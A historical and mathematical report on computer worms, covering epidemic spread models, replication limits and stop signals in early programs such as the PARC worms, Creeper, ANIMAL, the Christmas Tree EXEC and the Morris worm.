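# Computer worms as real cases of runaway self-replication

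## What is a computer worm, and what decides whether it spreads?

A computer worm is a program that runs by itself and spreads full working copies of itself to other machines. Each copy then does the same without human help. Programmers have written worms since the 1970s, some as experiments and many as attacks. Worms are among the few artificial things that copy themselves and have escaped their makers' control. Several contained code meant to limit the copying, but in most cases that code failed.

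### Worms, viruses and botnets

The definition above follows Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, an account of the Morris worm, which began spreading on 2 November 1988 and got into thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the Internet. Spafford distinguished worms from viruses, which are code that adds itself to another program and cannot run until that program runs.

People who analyzed the 1988 program disagreed about whether to call it a worm or a virus. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) called it a virus in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, the report of a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their argument depended on what counts as the host. The program did not modify other programs on disk, so it was not a virus if programs are the hosts. But it entered running processes and made them create a new process, which then tried to reproduce, much as a biological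 virus uses a cell. They also argued that a biological worm has segments, which this program lacked. Spafford replied that the argument relied on an unusual meaning of "host" and a lot of biology, when the terms were meant for computer professionals.

Some people also wanted to use "worm" only for harmless programs. Spafford objected that intent and damage are hard to judge, so the name should depend on how a program propagates. His rule is more useful for this report because a program with a harmless purpose can still copy itself out of control.

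The distinction between worms and viruses is not always clear. Some programs both spread across networks and infect files, and the antivirus researcher Peter Szor's chapter *Strategies of Computer Worms* (2005) treats worms as a subclass of viruses. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) distinguish viruses by their need for user action to spread, but concede that the distinction is not sharp.

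In what follows, a host is a machine that a worm can run on or has infected, and a copy is one running instance of the worm. One host may carry several copies.

A botnet is a set of infected hosts that an operator can command together. The word describes control, whereas "worm" describes a way of spreading, so a program can have either property without the other. Mirai, which took over cameras, video recorders and home routers in 2016, comes close to having both. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) call it "worm-like" in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. Mirai's copies searched for new devices and guessed their passwords, but they reported each success to a server, and a separate program installed the next copy. The operators used the resulting botnet to flood websites with traffic.

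### The cycle of a worm

To spread, a worm has to find another host, get into it, copy itself there and start the copy. The new copy then repeats these steps from that host.

Worms differ in how they carry out each step. The 1988 program found its targets largely by reading files on the host that listed other machines. Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 web servers on 19 July 2001, tried network addresses at random. A worm usually gets in through a weak password or a flaw in software that accepts outside connections. It may send a whole copy of itself, or a small first piece that fetches the rest. Some flaws let the new copy run immediately. If it has to wait until a user opens a file or restarts the machine, days or weeks may pass, as Weaver and colleagues point out. A failure at any of the four steps stops the worm, and a delay at any step slows the whole cycle.

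### Why growth is exponential at first and then levels off

The simplest mathematical model of a worm's spread uses two quantities. The first is N, the size of the vulnerable population, which is the set of all hosts the worm can infect. The second is K, the rate at which one copy finds and infects new hosts early on, when almost every vulnerable host is still clean. The share of vulnerable hosts that already carry the worm is written *a*.

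As the outbreak grows, copies increasingly hit hosts that already have the worm, and those hits add nothing. If copies choose their targets at random, only a fraction 1 − a of the hits land on clean hosts. In a short time dt, the N·a infected hosts therefore add N·a·K·(1 − a)·dt new ones. Dividing by N and by dt gives

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

This is the random constant spread model. At the start, *a* is close to zero and 1 − a is close to one, so the equation is nearly da/dt = K·a. Its solution is exponential growth, a = a₀·e^(Kt), where a₀ is the share at the outset. The doubling time is the time t at which e^(Kt) = 2, which is

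t = ln 2 / K ≈ 0.69 / K

Later, growth slows toward zero as clean hosts run out and the factor 1 − a shrinks, so the full curve is S-shaped. The worm takes about 6.6 doubling times to go from infecting 1% of the vulnerable population to infecting half of it, and the same again to go from half to 99%.

Antonakakis and colleagues give early doubling times of 9 minutes for Blaster (a Windows worm of 2003), 37 minutes for Code Red and about 75 minutes for Mirai. In the model, these give a K of roughly 4.6, 1.1 and 0.55 new hosts per copy per hour. A copy of Code Red therefore took nearly an hour to find one victim, which was fast enough for the outbreak to run its course within a day.

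For a worm that tries random addresses, K is the number of addresses a copy tries per hour multiplied by the chance that an address belongs to a vulnerable host. K is therefore proportional to the number of vulnerable hosts, as Weaver and colleagues also note. If administrators repair half of these hosts before the worm arrives, the doubling time becomes twice as long.

The model leaves out a lot by assuming that every host has the same speed and connection, that every copy can reach every host, and that N is fixed. It still fits some outbreaks well. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) compares it with the hourly count of Code Red's probes at one network when the worm re-emerged on 1 August 2001, and the two curves match closely. Slammer, a much faster worm from 2003, followed the model only until its own traffic clogged the networks.

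### Removal and the threshold

So far an infected host stays infected for ever. In practice people restart machines, clean them and repair the flaw. Let δ be the rate at which this happens, so that in a short time dt a fraction δ·dt of infected hosts loses the worm. If those hosts can catch it again, the equation becomes

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a) − δ·a

Early on this is close to da/dt = (K − δ)·a. The outbreak grows only while K exceeds δ. Its doubling time is then ln 2 / (K − δ), so a doubling time measured in a real outbreak reflects K − δ, not K alone. Equivalently, a copy lasts 1/δ on average and infects K/δ hosts in that time. If K/δ is below one, each generation is smaller than the last.

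Above the threshold, growth stops when new infections equal removals. Setting da/dt to zero gives a = 1 − δ/K. Solomon's *Epidemiology and Computer Viruses* derives the same level for viruses on personal computers, with the probability of detection in place of δ.

The table shows the effect in an invented example with 1,000 vulnerable hosts, ten of them infected at the start. Each copy of the worm reaches one vulnerable host per round, so K is 1. In the second column, nobody removes the worm. In the third, users clean half the infected hosts each round, but those hosts can be reinfected. In the last, users do the same, but administrators have repaired 600 of the 1,000 hosts beforehand, which cuts K to 0.4.

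| Round | No removal | Half removed each round | Half removed, 600 hosts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 39 | 22 | 8 |
| 4 | 149 | 48 | 6 |
| 6 | 474 | 100 | 5 |
| 8 | 924 | 190 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 311 | 3 |
| In the end | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |

Cleaning half of all infected hosts in every round, which would be a heroic effort on a real network, only slows the worm and leaves it on 500 machines. Repairing 600 hosts without any cleaning would not stop it either, since each copy would still add 0.4 of a host per round. Together the two measures push K below δ, and the outbreak shrinks from the start. (The rounds are coarser than the equation. A copy made during a round waits for the next one, so numbers without removal double once per round and not every 0.69 rounds.)

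White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, a study from IBM's research laboratory, note that an infection above the threshold may still die out by chance while copies are few. In the simplest random version of the model, an outbreak that begins with one copy fails with probability δ/K, the removal rate divided by the infection rate. White and colleagues also simulated 100 machines. When infection was five times as fast as removal, the number of infected machines rose and then levelled off, as the formula predicts (it puts the level at 80). When infection was 10% slower than removal, the virus infected a few machines and then died out.

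The threshold helps explain why most self-copying programs never spread widely. White and colleagues followed several hundred thousand office computers for six years and found that fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses for DOS, the operating system of the time, had turned up in a real incident. In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, Kephart and White (1993) attribute this partly to viruses falling below the threshold.

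A program can also fall below the threshold after it has spread, and it is not always clear which rate changed. Brain, an early virus that travelled on floppy disks, had become rare by the early 1990s. Solomon thought it was being detected more often, because Brain wrote its name on every disk it infected and users learned what the name meant. This would have raised δ. White and colleagues pointed instead to computers that started from hard disks, which Brain did not infect. This would have lowered K. The data do not go back far enough to choose between the two explanations, and both may be right.

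A worm's spread also depends on whether removing it leaves the host vulnerable. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the weak password in place, so the device could be infected again. Under such conditions a worm can persist indefinitely at a steady level, and Antonakakis and colleagues found Mirai hovering between 200,000 and 300,000 devices in September 2016. If a repair closes the flaw, the host leaves the vulnerable population for good. This lowers N, and K with it, and the outbreak eventually runs out of hosts.

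The shape of the network can shift the threshold. A worm that tries random addresses can reach almost any exposed host, but one that follows address books or shared disks can reach only its host's contacts. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues (2008) show in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* that an infection on a fixed network dies out when the ratio of its infection rate per link to its removal rate is below 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which hosts connect. A few very well-connected hosts make λ large, so an infection can survive even when the average host has few links. Tight local clusters can slow its growth. White and colleagues found that growth can be nearly linear when people exchange software mostly with their neighbours.

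### Limits that a worm can carry

Both defenders and the worm's author can affect K and δ. The author can do so by including a replication limit, which is code that restricts how much, how long or where the worm copies itself. Each kind of limit depends on some fact outside the copy that runs it.

| Limit | What the code does | What it has to know about the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| Presence check | A copy tests whether its host is already infected, and stops if so | Whether another copy is there |
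| Counter | A copy stops after a set number of copies or generations | How many came before it, a number that has to arrive intact |
| Expiry date | All copies stop or delete themselves at a set time | The correct date, usually from the host's clock |
| Restriction to certain targets | A copy spreads only to some hosts, or avoids some | What kind of host it has reached, or whose address it is |
| Stop signal | Copies stop when a message or condition from outside tells them to | Whether the signal has come, and whether it is genuine |

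These limits act on different parts of the model. A presence check keeps copies from piling up on one host, but it does little to slow the spread between hosts, because repeated infections already add nothing in the equation. The check also depends on an answer from the other copy, which may come too late. Eichin and Rochlis found such timing flaws in the 1988 program.

Limiting how many machines each copy can infect may not limit a worm's total spread. If every copy stops after two successful infections, each generation is still twice as large as the one before. To cap the total, a counter must pass from copy to copy and limit the number of generations. If each copy infects at most two machines and the worm stops after ten generations, there can be at most 2,047 copies, including the first.

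Restricting a worm to certain targets shrinks the vulnerable population. Mirai carried a fixed list of 340 million addresses to avoid, but this still left most of the Internet open. An expiry date doesn't change how fast the worm spreads before that date, but then, if it works, it removes every copy at once. Welchia, a worm from 2003, deleted itself on schedule in early 2004. But *Strategies of Computer Worms* reports that many worms have bugs in their expiry code and never stop, and that other people often alter a worm to remove the expiry date. A stop message from the worm's author needs a working channel to the copies, which many worms don't have.

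Any limit on a worm's spread has to work in nearly every copy. If a limit stops 99 of every 100 copies, but the rest keep spreading at Code Red's early pace among hosts that are still mostly uninfected and vulnerable, the number of active copies returns to its earlier level after 6.6 doublings, or about four hours.

### Containment and eradication

The same arithmetic distinguishes two goals that defenders may have. Containment means keeping a worm from spreading further or from being of use to anyone, though infected hosts may remain. Eradication means removing every copy so that the worm cannot start again. The US standards agency's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) also treats these as separate steps, and it divides containment into stopping the spread and preventing further damage.

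Defenders can sometimes contain a worm quickly. A network operator can block the traffic through which it spreads, which lowers K even if no machines are cleaned. Defenders can also take over the addresses that a botnet's hosts contact for commands and redirect that traffic to their own server, called a sinkhole. The hosts stay infected, but the botnet's operator can no longer command them through those addresses.

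Eradicating a worm is slow even after it stops spreading. If 100,000 hosts are infected and owners clean half of the remaining ones each month, getting down to one infected host takes about 17 months. Real outbreaks probably take longer, because the hosts still infected after a year tend to be ones nobody maintains, so their δ is close to zero. If someone then lifts the block while vulnerable hosts remain, K rises above δ again and a single surviving copy can restart the outbreak.

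## Did the earliest self-copying programs stay under control?

Most of the earliest self-copying programs did little harm, but seldom because of limits in their own code. The most instructive case is a small test worm that crashed about 100 computers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) around 1980, and that its creators stopped with a single message.

### Worms built to do useful work

Shoch and Hupp (1982) give a first-hand account of their programs in *The "Worm" Programs*. An earlier version, *Notes on the "Worm" programs*, dates from May 1980. PARC had more than 100 Altos, early personal computers linked by a local network. Cox (2008) explains in *Worms and Distributed Computations* that an Alto could hold only one program in memory, so people tended to close theirs before going home. The idle machines ran a memory test at night. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them together as one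 large computer.

They took the word "worm" from the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, a program that nobody can kill while the network exists. Their own worms were more modest. Each was a set of copies, called segments, that ran on different machines and stayed in contact. One worm put a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another kept a list of wake-up calls and telephoned users at the right time, even if one of its machines had failed. A third tested the network connections between as many as 120 Altos.

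In the simplest design, every segment carried the number of machines the worm should occupy. The worm stopped copying itself when it had that many segments and resumed if it had too few, which was unusual for a replication limit.

To keep count, each segment held a list of all the others and regularly sent each of them its status. With n segments, one round of reports takes n(n − 1) messages, which is 12 for four segments and 9,900 for 100. Many of the worms had only three or four segments. When a segment went too long without reporting, the others removed it from their lists and chose one machine to find a replacement.

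That machine worked upward through the network addresses from its own, sending each computer a query to check whether it was free. An Alto running the memory test replied that it was free. The segment then sent it a request to restart and load a program over the network from the segment. The Alto received a copy of the running program, ran some initialization code (to record which machine the copy was now on, for example) and joined the worm.

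The worms could occupy only Altos that accepted a request to run them, because nothing on the network could take an Alto away from a running program. Shoch and Hupp also left out any code for writing to a local disk, in case someone had left a disk in the drive.

The first worm Shoch and Hupp built did nothing except keep itself running. Since users rarely reclaimed their machines, they gave each segment of the worm a timer that stopped it after a random interval. The timers increased copying, because the remaining segments replaced every one that stopped.

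### The night a test worm ran away

Early in the experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight on a few machines to test the control code. In the morning they found that dozens of Alto computers had crashed. When they restarted one, the memory test ran briefly, but then the worm took over the machine and it crashed again.

They guessed that a copy of the program had become corrupted as it moved between machines, so that its initialization code no longer worked. That would have produced a loop:

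1. The worm is short of a segment, so a working segment looks for an idle machine.
2. It finds one and sends it the program.
3. The new copy crashes as it starts, and the machine goes down with it.
4. No status reports come from that machine. The worm is still short of a segment, and the search moves on.

If the guess is right, the limit on the worm's size never took effect, because it applied to working segments and no new segment worked long enough to be counted. The spread also would not have been exponential, since a crashed machine makes no copies. A few working segments could have crashed the building's Altos one after another, and each machine that someone restarted would have become a target again.

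The guess does not explain everything. Damage in transit should have spoiled only one copy and left the sender's intact. For every new machine to crash, the segments sending out the program must have held the bad code themselves. A segment needs its initialization code only once, so they could have kept running with it, but then the damage must have happened after they started. Shoch and Hupp wrote that they did not yet fully understand how worms grew out of control in this way.

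They also did not know where the working segments were in the large building, and some of the machines stood in locked rooms. But they had worried about something like this beforehand and had built in a stop signal. They used a separate control program to send a packet to stop every running segment, whatever else it was doing. All worm activity ceased, leaving "100 dead machines scattered around the building", probably most of the Altos at the center. A crashed Alto could not use the network, so someone had to walk to each one and restart it.

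### Why the stop signal worked

The stop signal did not depend on the worm's count of its segments, which had failed that night. The segments doing the damage were still running and could receive a packet. The crashed copies could not, but they were not spreading either.

It also helped that one organization owned the machines and the network, so Shoch and Hupp could send the stop packet to every segment without asking anyone or knowing where the segments were. Every segment contained the same stop code, and nobody had altered it. Shoch and Hupp describe no check that a stop packet was genuine, and they hardly needed one among colleagues in one building. On a network full of strangers, anyone who learned the packet's format could have shut the worms down. Someone who wanted a worm to survive there would have had reason to remove the stop code or restrict who could use it.

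Even at PARC, the method could have failed. If a cable or connecting device had broken that night, segments on the far side would have missed the packet and kept crashing machines.

### Creeper and Reaper

Shoch and Hupp knew of earlier programs on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. In 1971, Bob Thomas at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote Creeper for computers running the TENEX operating system. It began to print a file, stopped, found another TENEX machine, moved there with its data and started again. This first version occupied only one machine at a time, so it did not replicate itself. Ray Tomlinson then made a version that sometimes copied itself. He also wrote Reaper, which moved through the network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out.

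Creeper, which popular histories often present as the first computer virus, stayed under control by Ray Tomlinson's account. In answers he gave in 2014, reprinted in OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, he said Creeper demonstrated a system for moving programs to computers that had spare capacity or the right data. The operators of the other machines were collaborators who had permitted the installation of that system. At most 28 sites ran TENEX, the operating system Creeper ran on. The programmers ran Creeper only a few times, and Tomlinson said it never caused an unintended problem.

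So the effective controls were permission and a short list of allowed machines. Tomlinson expected the copies of a useful program of this kind to stop on their own when their work was done, but he saw that a bug could prevent this. A program that failed to recognize data it had already visited might keep copying itself and jumping between sites forever. He said this possibility led to Reaper, though when the interviewer asked about his motive, he said he wrote it purely for the satisfaction of having done it.

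Reaper needed a way to detect that it had finished. With only about 28 hosts on the network, it could keep a list and visit each one. A break in the network would have kept it from reaching them all, a weakness it shared with the PARC stop packet.

The evidence for all this is thin. Tomlinson had no surviving code and could not recall why copying had seemed interesting. Shoch and Hupp wrote much sooner after the events, but relied on what friends told them and warned that their history was probably incomplete and partly wrong. Neither Tomlinson nor Shoch and Hupp report how many copies ran at once or whether Reaper ever missed one.

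### ANIMAL

In 1974 John Walker wrote ANIMAL, a guessing game for Univac mainframe computers, and he soon grew tired of mailing tapes to people who wanted it. In January 1975, as he recounts in *The Animal Episode*, he added a routine called PERVADE. While someone played the game, PERVADE looked through every directory that the player could write to. If a directory had no copy of the game, or an older version, PERVADE put the current one there. It was designed not to overwrite an unrelated program with the same name.

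The control rule was therefore one current copy per directory. This is a presence check, and by Walker's account it worked: ANIMAL did not fill disks with duplicates. But it put no limit on the number of directories or machines. Shared directories carried the game from user to user until a privileged user played it, which put it in the system library for everyone. People then took it to other computers on the tapes they regularly exchanged. About a week after its release in San Francisco, it was well established on a company machine near Washington, D.C., and within a month or so it was at numerous Univac sites. (It was not quite a worm, since people had to play the game and carry the tapes.)

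Walker does not seem to have planned one effect of the copying. On a Univac system, typing only the name of a directory ran the program most recently added to it. Engineers near Washington used this feature to start their design software. After ANIMAL had copied itself into those directories, the same command started ANIMAL instead, which prompted them to think of an animal.

The spread also ended without anyone planning it. In 1976 Univac released a new operating system that changed the format of the tables PERVADE examined. PERVADE misread them, found no directory where it was safe to copy the game, and stopped copying. Walker's precautions against destroying other people's files had ended up limiting replication, and the limit lasted because nobody updated the routine. Walker thought the update would have been easy, but he no longer worked with Univac machines.

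Walker says that his colleagues proposed a second version of ANIMAL, called HUNTER, that would replace the first and delete itself on a set date, but that nobody needed it. *Scientific American* reported in March 1985 that someone had released such a program, and the story circulated for years. Walker had doubted the proposal at the time because a program that copies itself without limit is more likely to survive than one that deletes itself, and a single old copy on an archive tape could restart the spread. The same objection applies to the counter-worms that people later released.

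Walker's account is first-hand, and he had kept his source code and a record from the time. But he gives no count of copies or sites, and he never confirmed reports that Univac's distribution tapes contained the game.

### The Christmas Tree EXEC

In December 1987 a student at Clausthal-Zellerfeld in West Germany wrote an EXEC, a file of commands that users of IBM mainframes could run. It drew a Christmas tree on the screen, read two files listing the user's contacts, sent itself to everyone in them and then erased itself. According to Virus Bulletin (1990), the student said he had meant only to greet friends at his university. The program spread from a European academic network to BITNET, its American counterpart, and from there to VNET, IBM's internal network.

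The only limit was that each copy deleted itself after one run, but by then it had already sent new copies to the user's contacts. If a user had 50 contacts and one in ten of them ran the program, each run led to five more. An entry in a contact file could also be a mailing list, as Network World pointed out in *Christmas in March?* (1999), so a single entry might reach many people.

Copies could also come back. Allen (1994), in *Got this*, a message from an IBM address, compared the incident to two mail accounts that forward everything to each other, except that people had to run the program. Because it needed a person at every step, it does not meet the strict definition of a worm, though *Merry christma*, an account by IBM researchers (Capek, Chess and colleagues, 2003), calls it one. It damaged no files, but the volume of mail temporarily brought VNET to a standstill.

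*Melissa won't be at the Mozilla.org party* (Frantz, 1999) quotes a message of 21 December 1987 in which Ross Patterson explained why the Christmas Tree EXEC had spread so well. The networks connected many machines running the same IBM system, they delivered unrequested files in runnable form, and almost every user had a contact list. Patterson thought the Internet was safe from this particular program. Less than a year later, the Morris worm spread across the Internet by other methods.

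Even the dates are uncertain. Virus Bulletin dates the first infection on VNET to 15 December and the standstill to two days later. But IBM spokeswoman Linda Nardin said in the Los Angeles Times' *Does Your Computer Have a Virus?*, published within weeks of the event, that the program had spread widely through IBM's mail on 11 December. Her date is probably more accurate. In *A short history of Christmas malware*, Cluley adds that the program returned in 1990 and forced IBM to shut down a network of 350,000 terminals, but he gives no source.

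### Keeping the number of copies right

Neither Walker nor the German student could count the copies of his program after releasing it. Even though Shoch and Hupp could count theirs, they said the biggest problem in managing a worm was controlling its growth while keeping it stable.

Each segment of the worm could detect the others only through the messages that reached it. If the worm treated a silent segment as lost too soon, it made a replacement and ended up with an extra copy. Waiting too long left it with too few segments, and some worms died out. When a link carried messages in only one direction, one segment could have a complete list of the others while another searched for a replacement.

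A temporary break in the network was worse. Shoch and Hupp give the example of a worm with two segments, one on each side of the break. Each segment loses contact with the other and starts a replacement, so there are four segments when the connection returns. By the same reasoning, a worm of any size that splits into three groups can be three times as large once the groups reconnect, even though every segment followed its rule correctly.

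Shoch and Hupp made the segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that kept having trouble receiving reports now treated itself as faulty and deleted itself, so a mistake was more likely to leave too few copies than too many. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink a worm or shut it down if it outgrew set limits. After the test period, the worms ran without trouble until someone stopped them, in one case for more than a month. Even so, Shoch and Hupp wrote that designing control rules that respond quickly and remain stable was a challenge for further research.

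## Why did the Morris worm's check for existing copies fail?

The Morris worm included a check for existing copies, intended to keep extra copies from building up on a host. The check failed because many copies never took part in it, and those selected to quit kept spreading before they did. Within an hour or two of infection, a machine could be doing nothing except running copies of the worm.

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, released the worm on 2 November 1988. He wanted it to spread widely without drawing attention, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal against a criminal conviction. Extra copies would slow a host down and expose the worm, so the check for existing copies was meant to hide the worm as much as to restrain it.

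The worm got into Sun 3 and VAX computers by exploiting flaws in their mail program and in a service that looked up users, by guessing passwords, and by using lists of machines that accepted logins from one another without a password.

Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* gives a timeline for the main computer of the University of Utah's computer science department. The worm reached it at 8:49 pm Pacific time. The machine's load average, the average number of jobs in the queue to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that hour. It was 5 by 9:21 and 16 by 10:01. At 10:06 the machine reached its limit of 100 processes and became unusable. An administrator, Jeff Forys, killed the copies at 10:20, but new ones pushed the load to 27 about 20 minutes later, and he shut the machine down. After it restarted, the load reached 37 even though he was killing copies continuously.

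### The check, step by step

The analysts did not have Morris's source code. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, worked from versions that programmers had reconstructed from captured copies, as did Seeley and Eichin and Rochlis. Together they describe this sequence:

1. A new copy starts on a host and tries to infect another machine.
2. It draws a random number. In one case out of seven, it skips the remaining steps.
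3. Otherwise it tries to connect to a fixed address inside the host, where an existing copy should be listening.
4. If a copy answers, the two exchange fixed numbers that identify them as copies of the worm. Then each sends the other a random number.
5. If the sum of the random numbers is even, the new copy marks itself to quit. If the sum is odd, the listening copy does.
6. If the new copy has not marked itself to quit, it becomes the listener for later arrivals.

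Seeley gives the odd and even outcomes the other way round. This does not affect the number of copies, since both outcomes are equally likely and one copy quits either way.

### Where the check went wrong

The check could detect only a copy that was listening for connections. A copy that was not listening never took part in the random draw that decided which copy would quit, so it kept running until someone killed it or restarted the machine. Spafford called such copies immortal; they are called permanent below.

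The worm was designed to make one copy in seven permanent in the second step. Such a copy never looked or listened for others, so if it was the only copy on its host, the next one to arrive found no listener, just as it would on a clean machine.

Errors had the same effect. According to Spafford and Seeley, if the connection broke or the other side sent the wrong number, the new copy carried on and never listened. Eichin and Rochlis give a slightly different account, in which a copy that met an error while looking for a listener tried to become the listener. If another copy was already listening, the attempt failed and the new copy became permanent anyway.

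Copies could miss each other if they arrived close together, usually within five to 20 seconds by Eichin and Rochlis's estimate. On a clean host, each of them looked for a listener, found none and tried to become one. Only one could succeed, and the others became permanent. On a host that already had a listener, if the listener lost its draw against the first of several new copies, it closed the connections of those still waiting, and they carried on too. Copies probably arrived this close together often, because many were attacking the same machines.

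The check worked worst on busy hosts, where it mattered most. Each copy waited up to ten seconds for the other copy's random number, and a slow machine could miss that limit. Every new infection slowed the host further by making it compile part of the worm. The delays caused by extra copies therefore let more copies become permanent.

Listening copies were also slow to answer while they were guessing passwords. Morris had written the guessing code to pause after every ten accounts and respond to new copies. Spafford found that a counting error prevented these pauses in one stage of the guessing. Another stage, which tried every word in the computer's spelling dictionary, had no pauses.

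Even after a successful check, the copy that lost the draw did not stop at once. It only set a marker, which took effect at the end of a round of its main loop. Before quitting, the copy had to collect the names of hosts and users, try the obvious passwords for every account, and then try about ten words from a built-in list of 432. Seeley says this took several rounds, and in each round the copy tried to infect another host. During the outbreak, somebody suggested altering the system software so that every new copy would start with the marker already set. Eichin and Rochlis report that this change did almost nothing to stop the worm.

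Finally, the copies lost track of which hosts were already infected. Each one listed the hosts it had infected and avoided them, but after 12 hours it erased those entries and could attack the same hosts again. Seeley also notes that a new copy did not inherit its parent's list, so from the start it would try to infect the host it had just come from, along with others that already had the worm.

Spafford's 1988 report contradicts itself about one source of these repeated infections. Its description of the main loop says that copies that found no other target would attack a machine on their local network in every round, which helped overload hosts. But a footnote and a later passage say that a bug prevented these attacks, because the attack routine gave up whenever its target was on a network directly connected to the host. Eichin and Rochlis also doubted that the routine worked, and never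 saw the worm attack a randomly generated address in their tests.

But the bug did not protect local machines. Copies also took target names from system files, and Seeley thought those names would cover nearly all local hosts. At MIT's Statistics Center, local machines kept reinfecting each other, which baffled the staff. Spafford was probably right that local attacks overloaded hosts, but wrong about how the worm carried them out.

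Spafford (1989), in *The Internet Worm*, calls the one-in-seven rule the likely primary cause of the overloading, while Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on the timing flaws. Seeley blames the one-in-seven rule, the delay in quitting and the missing records, and suggests simulating the worm to learn more.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation shows how much the one-in-seven rule could matter. Suppose the worm has already reached every host in a group of machines, so that each new arrival lands on a host that has a copy. Each copy causes β arrivals per hour, and a share p of arrivals becomes permanent. Restarts remove copies at a rate δ. Assume for now that every other surplus copy quits at once. If n is the number of permanent copies, then

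dn/dt = (pβ − δ)·n

and the copies accumulate when pβ > δ. This is the same kind of threshold that decides whether a worm spreads between hosts, but here it applies to copies piling up on hosts that already have the worm.

The court says computers were typically shut down every week or two, and that Morris relied on this to clear surplus copies. In the table, δ is 1/168 per hour, based on an assumed rate of one restart a week. The values of β are invented.

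| Arrivals caused by each copy | One in seven permanent (p = 1/7) | One in 1,000 permanent (p = 1/1000) |
|---|---|---|
| One every two days | Copies halve in about 10 days | Copies halve in about 5 days |
| 2 per hour | Copies double in 2.5 hours | Copies halve in about 7 days |
| 20 per hour | Copies double in 15 minutes | Copies double in about 2 days |

Copies accumulate once each one causes more than one arrival a day if p is 1/7, or about six an hour if p is 1/1000. The real worm tried to infect a host on each pass through its main loop, which took roughly three minutes, so a copy with plenty of targets could have caused up to about 20 arrivals an hour. Morris's rule would have been safe only if reinfection was hundreds of times rarer than that. The court likewise concluded that he had underestimated how often copies would reach hosts that already had the worm.

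The figures from Utah are in the same range. The load there rose from 5 to 16 in 40 minutes, which is a doubling time of about 24 minutes. If the load was proportional to the number of copies and the one-in-seven rule was the only fault, each copy was causing about 12 arrivals an hour. The other faults also made copies permanent, so the true number could have been lower. (The load is only a rough guide, because it also included the work of compiling new copies.)

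The calculation is too kind to the worm in one respect, since copies that lost the draw did not quit at once. Suppose such a copy causes r more arrivals before it quits. Each arrival leads to another draw and another losing copy. If r is greater than one, the losing copies multiply even when p is zero. A new copy that lost had several rounds of attacks ahead of it, so r could easily have exceeded one where there were enough targets. (An older copy might already have tried its ten words, in which case it would quit within minutes.)

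This is a reason to doubt that the one-in-seven rule was the main cause. Reducing the rate to one in 1,000 would have removed most of the copies designed never to quit, but busy hosts might still have filled up with copies that were due to quit.

### A stop signal that outsiders could fake

According to the court, Morris feared that other programmers would make their computers falsely report that they already had the worm, so he made some copies ignore the answer. Spafford had guessed the same reason. Seeley suggested instead that ignoring the answer protected new copies from a listener that had stopped responding. The court's explanation is more reliable because it followed a trial, while Spafford and Seeley had only the code.

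Morris was right to expect that someone might fake a running copy to stop the worm. A new copy that obeyed the check would quit if a listening copy gave the right answers, and the numbers that identified a copy were the same in every copy. Anyone who took the worm apart could therefore have written a harmless program that gave those answers and made every such new copy quit.

The one-in-seven rule made this vaccine unreliable. Even if the fake listener worked perfectly, each arriving copy would still have had a one-in-seven chance of staying for good, so after five arrivals the chance that at least one had stayed would be 54%. Under a one-in-1,000 rule, it would have taken 693 arrivals for that chance to reach 50%. Such a rule would have slowed the buildup of copies, but it would also have let administrators keep the worm off their machines almost completely.

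Any stop signal that outsiders can send, like the packet at Xerox PARC, involves the same trade-off. If copies ignore the signal, defenders cannot use it to stop the worm, but neither can the author if the worm runs out of control.

According to Spafford's 1989 article, the Morris worm had no mechanism to halt its spread. When Morris saw that it was out of control, he could only tell administrators how to remove it.

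### The court's description of the check

The court's explanation of Morris's motive is valuable, but its description of the mechanism does not match the reconstructed code. The court wrote that the worm asked each computer whether it already had a copy, and copied itself there anyway at every seventh "yes". In the code, a new copy checked for others only once it was already running on the host, and it did not count the answers. Before the check, a random draw gave it a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check altogether.

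In the court's version, the host always gave a correct answer and the only mistake was choosing seven. In the code, however, the answer was often wrong, because permanent copies did not reply and a busy listener might reply too late. A larger number would have fixed neither problem.

The court did not need to get this right, because the appeal depended on the wording of a statute. But people still repeat its version. For example, *do you know what the morris worm is*, from Purdue University's cyberTAP program, says the worm copies itself anyway after seven "yes" responses.

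### The response

Cornell mail logs cited by Eichin and Rochlis suggest that Morris launched or tested the worm at 5:02 pm Eastern time, while Cornell's inquiry put the release shortly after 7:26 pm. Keith Bostic of the University of California, Berkeley, posted the first repair, for the mail program, at 5:58 the next morning, between ten and a half and 13 hours later. He also suggested renaming the program that compiled software. Renaming it blocked the worm's other routes too, because each new copy needed that program to start. At 10:18 that evening he posted a repair for the user-lookup service.

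People who knew each other and stayed up all night did most of this work. They were quick, but still too slow to prevent the overloading, since the machine at Utah had become unusable 77 minutes after the worm reached it.

Morris had tried to get a warning out earlier by contacting a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 am, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted an anonymous message with three steps for stopping the worm. One step dealt with the user-lookup service, which nobody else had yet identified as a way in. If the message had arrived promptly, administrators could have closed that route almost 19 hours before Bostic posted his repair.

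But the message got stuck at a mail relay that its operators had shut down because of the worm. Eichin and Rochlis write that the delay was 20 hours, but the mail headers they reproduce show a delay of about 47 hours, which agrees with Seeley's "almost two days". The court blamed a clogged network, but according to both technical accounts, the relay was off.

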